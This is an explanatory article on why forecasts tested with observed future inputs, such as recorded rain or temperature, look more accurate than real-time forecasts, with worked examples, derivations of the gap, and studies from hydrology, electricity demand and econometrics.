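# Why forecasts tested with observed future inputs look more accurate than they are in real time, and how to correct for it

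## What an observed-input test measures

Many forecasting models predict one quantity from others. A model of river flow needs rainfall, a model of electricity demand needs temperature, and a model of consumer spending may need next quarter's income. In real time, the future values of these inputs are unknown, so forecasters have to use predictions of them. Researchers who later test the model on past data have the observed values and often use those instead.

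A flood agency might use a model on Monday morning to forecast the flow under a bridge on Thursday morning. The model converts rain over the catchment (the land that drains to the bridge) into flow. On Monday, the agency has only a weather service's forecast of the rain between Monday and Thursday. Some years later, an analyst tests the model on a set of past floods. Nobody kept the old rain forecasts, but the rain gauge records are easy to download, so the analyst gives the model the recorded rain. The errors are small, but the agency could not have issued these forecasts at the time, because it had only the rain forecasts, which may have put a storm in the next valley.

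The *issue time* is when the forecaster makes the forecast, here Monday morning, and the forecast may use only information available by then. The *lead time*, or horizon, is the time between the issue time and the moment being forecast, here three days. The *target* is the quantity the forecaster wants to predict, here the flow. An *input* is any other variable the model uses. Statisticians also call inputs covariates, predictors or regressors, economists call them exogenous variables, and hydrologists call weather inputs forcings.

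Most such models use past inputs as well as future ones, since rain that fell last week still affects the river. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, write their day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in a form that suits almost any field:

ŷ = f(past target values, past inputs, future inputs)

Here ŷ is the forecast, f is the model, x is the value of a future input, observed later, and x̂ is the value forecast for that input at issue time. An *observed-input test* uses x as the last argument of f. A *real-time test* uses x̂ instead, and uses nothing that became available after the issue time. The *input error* is x − x̂. The *real-time gap* is the difference in error, or in skill, between the two tests at the same lead time.

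*Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) reports both tests for a district heating network and temperatures in Munich. The reference version uses measured temperatures for the 24 hours ahead. The other versions use temperatures from a single weather model run that started at 12:00 UTC before each forecast. All versions cover the same 208 daily forecast starts between June and December 2024, with the same heat-load histories and targets, so the comparison doesn't mix the effect of the inputs with the effect of easier or harder weather.

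An observed-input test gives the model the future inputs but not the future target. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, in *Forecasting with regression*, a section of their forecasting textbook, insist that the model must not be estimated on data from the forecast period. The test therefore measures how well the model turns correct inputs into the target, which is useful to analysts. The flood agency doesn't have the observed inputs in real time, so this accuracy is a best case for its forecasts.

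The two tests give the same result when all the inputs are known in advance, such as the day of the week, public holidays or a time trend. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos give the example of a model of Australian beer production whose only inputs are a trend and the season. The two tests also give the same result for a model that uses only past values of its own target.

### Names for the two tests

Economists and electricity forecasters mostly call a forecast *ex post* ("after the event") if it uses observed inputs and *ex ante* ("before the event") if it uses only information available in advance. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos consider only ex ante forecasts genuine. Energy researchers also call these forecasts *operational*. *Energy-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for energy forecasting, distinguishes operational models, which may use only information available when the forecast is issued, from ex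 post explanatory models.

Regression courses also distinguish *conditional* from *unconditional* forecasts. In the course notes *Regression-based Forecasting*, a conditional forecast assumes a value for the input, such as a rise in the interest rate, while an unconditional one requires a separate forecast of the input. An observed-input test is thus a conditional forecast in which the assumed values are the true ones. The term can mislead because it also covers other assumed values, so a "conditional forecast" in a central bank's report may be a what-if scenario with no claim about accuracy.

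Hydrologists speak of *perfect forecasts*, or perfect weather. "Perfect" describes the rain here. The river forecast that comes out of it can be poor.

The term *hindcast* needs the most care. Meteorologists use it for a forecast of a past date made from information before that date, which belongs in a real-time test. Oceanographers often use it for nearly the opposite, a wave model run with reconstructed past winds. Readers can tell which test a study used by checking where its future inputs came from.

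### Four kinds of weather data

An *archived forecast* is a forecast saved when it was issued, with its issue time and lead time. It is the best evidence of what information a forecaster had at the time. But weather services keep changing their models, so a ten-year archive mixes forecasts from several systems of different quality, and older periods may have no archive.

A *reforecast*, which meteorologists also call a hindcast, fills that gap. The weather service runs one fixed version of its system for past dates, using only data from before each date. The Munich temperatures came from such a set. *Testing discharge assimilation strategies to enhance short-range AI-based operational rainfall–runoff forecasts* (Saint-Fleur, Gaume and colleagues, 2026) also used reforecasts of rain to test models of American rivers for 1989–1991, because the database it used has no real-time archive for those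 years. For French rivers in 2018–2021, both reforecasts and archived real-time forecasts were available.

A *reanalysis* is a reconstruction of past weather that combines a weather model with observations from the time. Kaljevic and colleagues took their Californian temperatures from ERA5, the best-known reanalysis, which is produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A reanalysis contains measurements from the day it describes, so a test that uses it for future inputs is an observed-input test. People sometimes mistake it for forecast data because it is made partly with a weather model.

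An *ensemble* is a set of alternative forecasts of the same quantity. Li (2022), in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting*, explains that the weather service runs its model many times, up to about a hundred, with slightly different starting conditions or model assumptions. The weather is fairly predictable if the runs stay close together, but not if they scatter. An ensemble can also come from past weather records. Saint-Fleur and colleagues built one from the weather on the same calendar dates in other years, with 18 alternatives for each American forecast. This climatological ensemble reflects only what is usual for the season and has no information about the coming storm. Real forecasts mostly fall between it and perfect knowledge of the weather.

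### Measuring the error

Suppose the agency's analyst has both observed and forecast rainfall for five past floods and runs the model once with each. The figures below are invented and give the flow, in cubic metres per second, three days after the forecast was issued.

| Flood | Observed flow | Forecast with observed rain | Forecast with forecast rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | 140 |
| B | 140 | 130 | 120 |
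| C | 180 | 190 | 180 |
| D | 220 | 210 | 260 |
| E | 260 | 240 | 200 |

Write y for the observed flow, ȳ for its mean, ŷ for the forecast and n for the number of floods.

The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the miss:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|

With observed rain the misses are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, so the MAE is 12. With forecast rain they are 40, 20, 0, 40 and 60, so the MAE is 32. Electricity forecasters often divide each miss by the observed value and report the average as a percentage, the MAPE. Here the MAPE is 7% with observed rain and 19% with forecast rain.

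The *mean squared error* squares the misses before averaging:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²

The MSE is 160 with observed rain and 1,440 with forecast rain. It rose ninefold while the MAE rose less than threefold, because squaring gives large misses far more weight. Flood E alone accounts for half of the 1,440. Since a wrong rain forecast tends to produce a few large misses rather than many small ones, the choice between MAE and MSE can change how serious the gap looks. The RMSE, which is the square root of the MSE, is in cubic metres per second and rises from about 13 to about 38.

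Hydrologists prefer a score without units, the *Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency*:

NSE = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

The denominator is the total squared error from always predicting the mean flow. A perfect forecast scores 1, predicting the mean scores 0, and a worse forecast scores below 0. The five observed flows have a mean of 180, and their squared differences from it add up to 16,000. The squared errors add up to 800 with observed rain and 7,200 with forecast rain, so the NSE is 0.95 in the observed-input test and 0.55 in the real-time test, a real-time gap of 0.40.

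Dividing the difference between the two MSEs (1,280) by the variance of the flow (3,200) gives the same gap, 0.40. The same increase in MSE therefore lowers the NSE more on a river whose flow varies less. If the variance were 1,600, an increase of 1,280 would lower the NSE by 0.80. Comparisons of the gap between rivers should therefore include the MSE as well.

*R²* goes by one name and has two formulas. Some authors mean the squared correlation between forecast and observation:

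R² = [corr(y, ŷ)]²

For the five floods, R² as squared correlation is 0.97 with observed rain and 0.56 with forecast rain, close to the NSE. But the two measures can differ greatly. A model that predicted every flood 40 too high would have an R² of 1 but an NSE of only 0.5, because correlation ignores a constant bias. Other papers, and much machine-learning software, compute "R²" with the NSE formula, so two papers' values are comparable only if both used the same formula.

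The mean is also an easy benchmark to beat. At short lead times, a river's flow tomorrow is often close to its flow today, so Saint-Fleur and colleagues also score their models against persistence, a forecast that repeats the latest observed flow. A model with a high NSE when tested with observed rain may barely improve on persistence.

### How common observed-input tests are

Saint-Fleur and colleagues write that researchers evaluate most published hydrological models mainly as if weather forecasts were perfect, which they warn may overstate how well the models would perform in operation. Li writes that most academic work on electricity demand forecasting uses the actual weather for the forecast period, whereas power companies have to use weather forecasts. Li attributes this difference largely to a shortage of historical weather forecasts. Fay and Ringwood (2010) had already noted, in *On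 the Influence of Weather Forecast Errors in Short-Term Load Forecasting Models*, that researchers typically build and test demand models on actual weather readings.

Competitions followed the same practice. Hong (2018) lists three in energy forecasting, including the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2012, which gave contestants the actual temperatures for the period they had to forecast. The 2012 contest also asked them to estimate values for gaps in the middle of the record, and they could use data from after each gap. Hong notes that perfect temperatures favour temperature-based models, so the rankings of such contests partly reflect the rules.

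These are experts' summaries of their own fields, and none is based on a count of papers. Hong supervised Li's dissertation, so their accounts are hardly independent. But Fay and Ringwood, writing in Ireland twelve years earlier, described the same practice, and the hydrologists reached their view separately.

The evidence from economics is older and looser. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Sample Period Simulations and Mechanical Ex Post Forecasts*, tested econometric models with the exact future values of the exogenous variables to isolate the models' own error, and called the situation "unrealistic". Meese and Rogoff (1983) gave exchange-rate models the realised values of their future inputs, and the models still did no better than a random walk, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is. This unfair advantage makes the models' failure stronger evidence against them, though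 it would have been a serious flaw in the test if they had succeeded.

The closest general statement is about a related fault, the use of revised data. Ince and Molodtsova (2012) say in *Real-Time Out-of-Sample Exchange Rate Predictability* that most studies of exchange-rate predictability use data that the public did not have when the forecasts were made. They mean later revisions of economic statistics, which change a past quarter's figure after its first publication. A tester can replace every future input with a forecast and still break the real-time rule, because the past inputs include corrections made after the forecast was issued.

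### From one test to the other

An analyst who has only an observed-input result can first make a rough estimate of how much it overstates real-time accuracy, based on the size of the input errors and how strongly the target responds to them. This takes little work, and for a one-day forecast with good inputs the difference may be too small to justify doing more. Otherwise, the analyst can check whether each input value, past or future, existed when the forecast was issued, then rerun the past forecasts with archived forecasts or reforecasts of the inputs, or with simulated input errors where no archive survives.

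By comparing results from observed and forecast inputs for the same dates and lead times, the analyst can separate the model's error from the error in the inputs. Retraining on forecast inputs makes more sense after this comparison, since it can recover only part of the gap and the analyst needs a baseline to judge it against. The last step is to rescore the rival models on forecast inputs, because the model chosen on observed inputs may be the wrong one to put into service. Saint-Fleur and colleagues found that the ranking of their models changed markedly when forecast weather replaced observed weather.

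## Why observed inputs lower the measured error

The formula behind a rough estimate of the real-time gap is easiest to derive for a linear model with one input:

y = βx + ε

The slope β is the change in the target y for each one-unit change in the input x. The *model error* ε is the effect of everything else on y, such as a factory closure when the model predicts electricity demand from temperature. To keep the algebra short, suppose that x and y are departures from their long-run averages, x and ε are unrelated, and the analyst knows β.

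In an observed-input test the forecast is βx and the miss is ε, so

observed-input MSE = σε²

where σε² is the variance of ε. In a real-time test the forecast is βx̂, and the miss is

y − βx̂ = β(x − x̂) + ε = βu + ε

where u is the input error. Squaring this and averaging over many forecasts gives

real-time MSE = σε² + β²σu² + 2β·cov(u, ε)

The model's own error, σε², appears in both tests, and better input forecasts can't reduce it. The term β²σu² is the input error as it reaches the target. It is never negative, and it grows with the square of the slope, so doubling the slope quadruples it for the same input error. Here σu² has to be the mean squared input error, not just the variance, because a steady bias in the input forecasts also adds to the forecast error. In *On the Performance of Forecasting Models in the Presence of Input Uncertainty*, Sangrody, Sarailoo and colleagues (2017)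 found such a bias in the US weather service's forecasts for a solar power site in New York State, where the day-ahead cloud cover forecast was on average 11 percentage points higher than observed.

The covariance term depends on whether the two errors tend to push the target the same way. Suppose a summer demand model uses temperature but not humidity, and the weather service tends to forecast temperatures too low on humid days. Demand on those days then tends to exceed the forecast both because the model leaves out humidity and because the temperature input is too low, so the gap is larger than β²σu². If the errors tend to offset each other, the covariance term is negative and the gap shrinks. Analysts making quick estimates usually assume the errors are unrelated, which sets the term to zero.

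In an invented example, demand rises by 300 megawatts for each extra degree, the temperature forecast typically misses by 1.5 degrees, and the model's RMSE with observed temperatures is 600 megawatts. The input error contributes 300 × 1.5 = 450 megawatts. The squared errors add, so the real-time RMSE is √(600² + 450²) = 750 megawatts, a quarter higher than in the observed-input test. If the temperature forecast missed by only 0.75 degrees, the real-time RMSE would be about 641 megawatts, only 7% higher, because squaring reduces the relative weight of the smaller error.

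With several inputs, each one adds its own β²σu², and each pair of inputs adds a covariance between their errors. In a model with feedback, β must be the full effect of the input after the feedback has run its course. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error*, work this out for a small model of the economy in which consumption depends on disposable income and investment depends on national income. An error in the forecast of government spending changes predicted national income by that error times

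1 / (1 − b(1 − e) − c)

where b is the share of extra disposable income that people consume, e is the share of extra national income that never reaches households, and c is the extra investment per dollar of national income. With invented values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the multiplier is about 2.9, so a mistake of $2 billion in government spending becomes one of about $6 billion in national income.

The error bars that statistical software prints can also leave out the uncertainty in future inputs. The usual textbook formula for the standard error of a forecast treats those inputs as certain. Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, gave formulae for when they are uncertain, both for a single equation and for a complete system of equations. *Forecasting Details*, part of a manual for the SAS statistics software, warns that the program's standard errors will be too small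 if the user supplies future input values, because it treats those values as certain. An analyst who runs an observed-input test can therefore get a small error and a narrow error bar that seems to confirm it.

### The effect on R²

The formula becomes simpler when x̂ is the best possible forecast of x, meaning the average value of x over all the occasions on which the forecaster would have had the same information. The errors of such a forecast are unrelated to the forecast itself, since otherwise the forecaster could use the relation to improve it. The variance of the input then splits into a part that the forecast captures and a part that it misses:

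Var(x) = Var(x̂) + σu²

Let ρ be the correlation between the forecast and the observed input. For a best forecast, ρ² is the captured share, Var(x̂)/Var(x). The variance of the target is β²Var(x) + σε². Assuming that cov(u, ε) is zero, the two tests give

observed-input R² = 1 − σε²/Var(y) = β²Var(x)/Var(y)

real-time R² = 1 − (σε² + β²σu²)/Var(y) = β²Var(x̂)/Var(y)

Dividing the second line by the first leaves Var(x̂)/Var(x), so

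real-time R² = observed-input R² × ρ²

The two definitions of R², the NSE formula and the squared correlation, agree in this case.

If β = 2, Var(x) = 1, σε² = 1 and σu² = 0.4, the variance of the target is 4 + 1 = 5. With observed inputs, the MSE is 1 and R² is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. With forecast inputs, the MSE is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 and R² is 1 − 2.6/5 = 0.48. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.6, the share of the input's variance that the forecast captures, gives the same R². Using forecast inputs therefore lowers R² by two-fifths and raises the MSE by 160%, even though the input forecast has a respectable correlation of 0.77 with the observations.

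Many real input forecasts are not best forecasts in this sense. A single run of a weather model produces storms and heatwaves about as strong as real ones, even at lead times when it can't place them reliably, so its forecasts vary about as much as the observations. If x̂ has the same variance as x, then σu² = 2(1 − ρ)Var(x), and the real-time R² by the NSE formula is the observed-input R² times (2ρ − 1). With the same correlation of 0.77, the result is 0.44 instead of 0.48. A forecast closer to the average would have done slightly better with the same information.

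Since ρ² multiplies the observed-input R², an input closely tied to the target can produce an excellent test result and still be of little use in real time. Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues (1972), in *An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models*, give the extreme example of a "model" in which national product equals p times X, where both p and X come from outside the model. Its forecasts would always be perfect with the observed values of p and X, but nobody could forecast with it. They call the example unrealistic, but add that someone could build a model that ties every part of demand and supply closely to outside variables. Such a model would do very well in an observed-input test, because the test supplies the values of the outside variables, and forecasting those is the hard part of the problem.

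### When to leave an input out

A forecaster who has no good forecast of an input can drop it from the model. In the linear model this is the same as assuming that x will equal its average, and the MSE is then σε² + β²Var(x). With a forecast input it is σε² + β²σu², if the errors are unrelated. Using the forecast therefore helps only if its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the input. In the example, dropping the input gives an MSE of 5 and using its forecast gives 2.6. If the forecast's mean squared error were 1.2 instead of 0.4, using it would give an MSE of 5.8, and the model would do better without the input.

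The best forecast never fails this test, because it is always at least as accurate as forecasting the average. Cruder forecasts can easily fail it. For example, if a forecaster uses today's value of an input as the forecast of its future value, the forecast has the same variance as the input. By the formula above, its mean squared error is then below that variance only if the correlation between today's value and the future one exceeds 0.5.

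The rule, which economists now call Ashley's index, goes back to a 1983 paper by the economist Richard Ashley on using macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to other forecasting models. His *On the Optimal Use of Suboptimal Forecasts of Explanatory Variables* (1985) also deals with imperfect input forecasts. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) adds three statistical procedures for applying the rule, one using a ratio, one using a difference and one Bayesian. Such tests are useful because an analyst with only a few dozen past input forecasts can't measure their mean squared error precisely.

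Allen's *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* (1984) restated Ashley's theorem and applied it to cranberries. The theorem says that if the mean squared error of the input forecast exceeds the input's variance, a forecast of the target that ignores the input will be at least as good as one that includes it. A mean squared error below the variance doesn't guarantee that including the input helps, and Ashley's experiments suggested that the benefit is doubtful whenever the ratio of error to variance is above about 0.7.

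The inputs of a real model are correlated. When an analyst drops one and refits the model, the remaining inputs take over part of its effect, so the error variance rises by less than β²Var(x). A forecast of that input therefore improves on leaving it out only if the forecast's mean squared error is smaller than the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can't explain, rather than the full variance. Estimating the extra slope β from a short record also adds some error.

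Allen wanted to forecast cranberry yields in Massachusetts for the growers' cooperative Ocean Spray, which had to decide how many storage bins to lease. The data covered the 48 years from 1932 to 1979. The basic model had a time trend and two indicators for changes in cultivation, sprinkler irrigation and wet harvesting, all of which a forecaster can know in advance. Adding December, February and July temperatures improved the fit, but a forecaster working in December would have to predict them. Allen predicted them with a statistical model of monthly temperature. For July, the mean squared error of the temperature forecasts was 3.20 and the variance of the temperature was 2.98, so July failed the test. December (13.87 against 14.81) and February (15.71 against 17.19) passed, but their ratios of error to variance were above 0.9.

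| Temperatures added to the basic model | MSE of yield |
|---|---|
| None | 57.32 |
| Observed February | 49.87 |
| Forecast February | 60.52 |
| Observed December and February | 48.94 |
| Forecast December and February | 62.07 |
| Observed December, forecast February | 64.65 |

Including temperatures clearly improves the model when they are observed, but when they are forecast the model does worse than it would with no weather inputs. February accounts for nearly all of the deterioration. Observed February temperatures lowered the MSE by 7.45. Under the simple formula, which assumes unrelated errors and no overlap between inputs, switching to forecast temperatures would have cancelled about 91% of that reduction. The switch actually raised the MSE by 10.65. Either February temperature overlapped with the trend and the cultivation indicators, or its forecast errors happened to fall in years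 when the model was already wrong in the same direction.

In the last row of the table, replacing the December forecast with the observed December temperature made the yield forecast worse, because the December and February errors had partly cancelled each other out. So making one input more accurate doesn't guarantee a better forecast while the others are still wrong.

Allen concluded that Ocean Spray should start the season with the trend and the cultivation indicators alone, then add the December and February temperatures as each became available. The figures in the table come from the same years Allen used to fit the models. The temperature forecasts looked only one month ahead, and a December forecast of February would be less accurate. Allen reports that forecasts for 1980–83 confirmed the results but doesn't print them. He also doubts how far the example generalises, since long-range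 weather is unusually hard to predict.

The variance in Ashley's rule measures how far the input strays from its past average. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, consider the case where that average shifts. They find that using forecasts of the input then gives a smaller bias than leaving the input out only if the forecasts are closer to the new average than the old average is. Suppose the oil price has averaged $50 a barrel and settles at $90. A forecast of $75 is $15 off but still helps, because leaving out the oil price in effect means forecasting $50, which is $40 off. A forecast of $140 is $50 off, so it would be worse than leaving oil out.

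### When the gap disappears or reverses

Real-time forecasts beat observed-input ones when the covariance term is negative and large enough to outweigh β²σu². For a positive slope, the correlation between the input error and the model error has to be below

−βσu / (2σε)

In the worked example, a reversal requires a correlation of −0.63, which is strong and would rarely arise by accident. If the model error had a variance of 16 instead of 1, a correlation of −0.16 would be enough. A reversal is therefore most likely when the model is poor and the input errors are small in comparison, as with the macroeconomic models of the 1960s.

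Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Comparisons of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, reran the forecasts of two American models for the period from the third quarter of 1966 to the third quarter of 1969. One model was from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania and the other from the Office of Business Economics (OBE) at the US Department of Commerce. The forecasters had changed the constant terms of the equations when they thought a model was going wrong, so Haitovsky and colleagues ran each model with the original adjustments, with adjustments set by a fixed rule based on past errors, and with none. The table gives the average absolute error in gross national product, in billions of dollars.

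| Model and adjustments | One quarter ahead, real-time | One quarter ahead, observed inputs | One year ahead, real-time | One year ahead, observed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton, forecasters' own | 3.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Wharton, fixed rule | 9.6 | 11.0 | 14.3 | 13.8 |
| Wharton, none | 28.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 | 23.8 |
| OBE, forecasters' own | 2.1 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| OBE, fixed rule | 4.7 | 4.6 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
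| OBE, none | 6.3 | 6.4 | 17.5 | 19.4 |

The real-time forecasts were more accurate in eight of the twelve comparisons, including all four that used the forecasters' own adjustments. This surprised Haitovsky and colleagues, who thought the forecasters had used the adjustments to pull the model towards their own view of the economy. The forecasters had good grounds for that view, because they issued the first forecast halfway through the quarter it described, when some monthly figures were already out.

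Observed inputs can add error to the test when the forecaster has adjusted the model's output to match a judgment about the target. Suppose the forecaster believes that the target will be m. The model with forecast inputs gives βx̂, so the forecaster adds an adjustment of m − βx̂ and issues m. The real-time error is y − m, which does not depend on the input error u = x − x̂. If an analyst later substitutes the observed input but keeps the adjustment, the forecast becomes βx + m − βx̂ = m + βu, which includes the input error.

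In an unemployment example from Haitovsky and colleagues, the model predicts 7% for the quarter, but early figures for the first month show 6%, so the forecaster changes the equation until the model gives about 6.1%. If the model had predicted 7% only because of a wrong input, correcting that input afterwards would move the forecast away from 6.1%, and probably away from the actual rate.

Evans and colleagues add that forecasters know how their models respond to each input, and may change the input assumptions until the result looks reasonable. If the model tends to predict too little growth, a forecaster might assume too much government spending to compensate. The input error and the model error then have opposite effects on the forecast, which makes the covariance in the formula negative. This could explain why even the unadjusted models did no better with observed inputs in half of the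 cases.

The input errors were also small compared with the models' errors. One quarter ahead, Wharton's forecasts of government spending missed by $1.6 billion on average. Even if the model tripled that error, it would be only about $5 billion, while the unadjusted Wharton model missed national product by more than $27 billion with either forecast or observed inputs. The study covers no more than 13 quarters, none in a recession, and Haitovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may have offset each other by chance in such a small sample. But the errors offset each other in both models, and the forecasters' habits are a plausible cause.

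Armstrong (1978), in *Forecasting with Econometric Methods*, surveyed a wider set of studies and sorted them by the kind of test they used. Simple extrapolation of past values was more accurate than econometric models with observed inputs in six of eight studies, even though it used no future information. The models did better than human judgement in three studies out of four. Armstrong found no evidence in the observed-input studies that econometric methods were superior. In the 16 real-time comparisons, the models were more accurate in six, about equal in three and less accurate in seven. The comparisons that favoured the models and those that did not both include work by the economist Stephen McNees.

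Armstrong compares models with rival methods, so his results don't measure the real-time gap directly. Still, if observed inputs had been a large advantage, the econometric models should have won most of the tests in which they had them. The likely reason they didn't is that σε² was so large that removing β²σu² made little difference. His survey covers economics and other social sciences, where models are usually much weaker than in hydrology or electricity demand, so its results shouldn't reassure anyone who works with weather inputs.

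A model can also fail because the relation between its variables changes. Hendry and Mizon simulated a small system with 100 past observations, then raised the influence of the target's previous value from 0.5 to 0.75. When the outside input had an average of 5, the forecasts after the change were badly wrong, and about equally so whether the model had the exact future values of that input or left it out. An analyst who compared tests with observed and forecast inputs in such a period might find almost no gap and conclude that the input forecasts were excellent, when in fact the model had broken down.

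Economists disagree about how much credit a forecaster deserves when errors cancel. Evans and colleagues compare a forecast that misses by $10 billion only because of a wrong guess about the inputs with one that has the right inputs and still misses by $10 billion. They think most neutral observers would prefer the first. They also cite an American tax surcharge that took effect in July 1968, although a year earlier forecasters had widely expected it to cover the whole year. They considered a forecast that was too low by only the effect of the delay better than one that was right but assumed no surcharge. Zarnowitz (1992), in *On Short-Term Predictions of General Economic Conditions*, agrees that a forecast can be "correct for the wrong reasons", but finds wrong assumptions a poor excuse for a forecaster whose average record is below par. The real-time error is the right figure for judging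 the forecasts that people actually received, even when some of it cancelled by luck.

Measurement error in the "observed" input can produce negative covariance even with no forecaster involved. Suppose the analyst has x + v instead of the true x, where the measurement error v has variance σv² and is unrelated to the other errors. With β at its true value, the observed-input MSE becomes σε² + β²σv², while the real-time MSE is still σε² + β²σu². The gap, now β²(σu² − σv²), is zero when the forecast is as accurate as the measurement and negative when the forecast is more accurate. The forecast can be more accurate if the only rain gauge is outside the catchment and the weather model covers all of it.

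Estimating the gap from the recorded data overstates it by 2β²σv². The difference between the measured and forecast inputs has variance σu² + σv², so the estimate is β²(σu² + σv²).

Sangrody and colleagues tested solar power forecasts using cloud cover data that the weather service forecast as a continuous percentage but recorded in five categories. They converted the categories to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and attribute part of the error in their observed-input test to this rounding. The rounding can't have moved any reading by more than 12.5 percentage points, however, and the day-ahead forecasts differed from the recorded values by 26.5 points on average. It would therefore have removed only part of the gap between the errors with observed and forecast inputs.

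## How the gap grows with the forecast horizon

The relation real-time R² = observed-input R² × ρ² applies separately at each lead time. The correlation ρ between the forecast and observed values of the input falls as the lead time grows. Weather services, for example, predict tomorrow's temperature well and the temperature in two weeks hardly at all. An observed-input test doesn't show this decline because it uses the true input at every lead time, so the gap usually widens with the horizon. How fast it widens depends on how soon the input becomes unpredictable and how much of the target depends on inputs already observed.

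### A formula for each lead time

The simplest model of a partly predictable input is a first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fixed fraction φ of the previous value plus a random shock η:

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + η(t+1)

As before, x is a departure from its long-run average. If φ is 0.8 and today is 10 degrees warmer than normal, the best forecast is 8 degrees above normal for tomorrow and 6.4 for the day after. The shocks have variance σx²(1 − φ²), which keeps the variance of x at σx². Applying the equation h times gives

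x(t+h) = φ^h·x(t) + η(t+h) + φ·η(t+h−1) + … + φ^(h−1)·η(t+1)

At issue time t the forecaster knows x(t) but none of the later shocks. The best forecast is φ^h·x(t), and the input error is the sum of the shocks, with variance

σu² = σx²(1 − φ²)(1 + φ² + … + φ^(2(h−1))) = σx²(1 − φ^(2h))

The forecast thus captures a share φ^(2h) of the input's variance. This share is ρ², so

real-time R² at lead h = observed-input R² × φ^(2h)

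The table uses φ = 0.8 and an observed-input R² of 0.80. The last column is for a forecaster who assumes the input will keep its latest value, so the real-time R² equals the observed-input R² times (2φ^h − 1).

| Lead (steps) | Observed input | Best forecast of the input | Latest value of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
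| 5 | 0.80 | 0.09 | −0.28 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.04 | −0.46 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | −0.63 |

With the best forecast of the input, R² falls by more than a third at the first step and is close to zero after seven steps. It never becomes negative, because the best forecast moves towards the average as it has less information to use. The gap therefore levels off at 0.80, the loss from leaving the input out. From the fourth step on, repeating the latest value is worse than leaving the input out. A single run of a weather model has the same weakness at long lead times.

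The R² falls more slowly when the persistence φ is higher. It halves after ln 0.5 / (2 ln φ) steps, which is 1.6 steps for φ = 0.8 and 6.8 for φ = 0.95.

If the target responds quickly to the weather, a published score that hardly falls between one-day and ten-day forecasts is a warning sign that the test used observed weather. A gentle decline doesn't rule this out, because many models also use recent values of the target, which become less informative at longer leads whatever the source of the weather data.

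Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a small initial error in a weather forecast grows slowly at first, then faster, and finally levels off at the error of a forecast based on the climate average. The autoregression doesn't quite match this pattern, since it implies that the largest loss of accuracy comes at the first step. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (2026) uses a logistic curve instead. Two numbers determine the curve: the day-ahead error relative to the final error, and the lead time at which the forecast has lost almost all its value.

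Suppose the RMSE of the input forecast is 20% of its final level at one day and 95% at ten days. A logistic curve through these points gives 40% at three days and 82% at seven. With the same observed-input R² of 0.80, the real-time R² is 0.77 at one day, 0.67 at three, 0.27 at seven and 0.08 at ten. An analyst who checked only the first two or three days would find a small gap and could wrongly assume it stays small for a week.

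### The memory of the system

So far the target has depended only on the input at the same moment. A river's flow depends on the rain of the past days or weeks, and much of that rain has already fallen when the forecaster issues the forecast. Suppose the target depends on the K most recent values of the input:

y(t+h) = w(0)·x(t+h) + w(1)·x(t+h−1) + … + w(K−1)·x(t+h−K+1) + ε

The weight w(k) is the effect of the input k steps earlier. Only inputs dated after the issue time t need forecasts. There are h of these, or K if h is larger than K.

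To keep the algebra short, suppose that the weights are equal, that one day's rain gives no information about the next day's, and that the forecaster has no rain forecast and assumes average rain. For h up to K,

real-time R² = observed-input R² × (1 − h/K)

and beyond that it is zero. If the observed-input R² is 0.80, a small catchment with K = 2 days has a real-time R² of 0.40 at one day and zero from the second day on. A large river with K = 30 days still has 0.77 at one day, 0.72 at three and 0.61 at seven. A useful rain forecast raises all these figures. If it captures a share s(j) of the variance of rain at lead j, each forecast day costs (1 − s(j))/K instead of 1/K.

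Timing errors also matter less in slow systems. If a storm arrives a day late, the rain forecast is too high on one day and too low on the next. These errors nearly cancel in the forecast for a river whose flow depends on the past month's rain, but the forecast for a small stream puts the peak on the wrong day.

Saint-Fleur and colleagues estimated how long rain affects river flow in their 531 American catchments by correlating flow with rain on earlier days. The correlation was highest for rain one to three days before, so they put the typical response time below three days. They therefore expected one-day forecasts to depend partly on rain that had already fallen, and forecasts for three to seven days ahead to depend mostly on forecast rain. In catchments like these, testing a five-day forecast with observed inputs gives very little information about its real-time accuracy.

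Li and Yuan (2023), in *Daily Streamflow Forecasts Based on Cascade Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Model*, measured the effect of catchment size by forecasting the flow of 49 rivers in the Yangtze basin 1 to 15 days ahead. Their model was an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward through a sequence of inputs. One version used only past data, another added rain predicted by a second LSTM, and another added the observed future rain.

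They scored the forecasts with the *modified Kling–Gupta efficiency*, usually written KGE′:

KGE′ = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (m − 1)² + (v − 1)²]

Here r is the correlation between forecast and observed flow, m is the mean forecast flow divided by the mean observed flow, and v is the same ratio for the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A perfect forecast scores 1. KGE′ and NSE have different zero points. For example, a forecast with the right mean and variability but a correlation of only 0.4 has a KGE′ of 0.4 but an NSE of −0.2, which is worse than always forecasting the mean observed flow.

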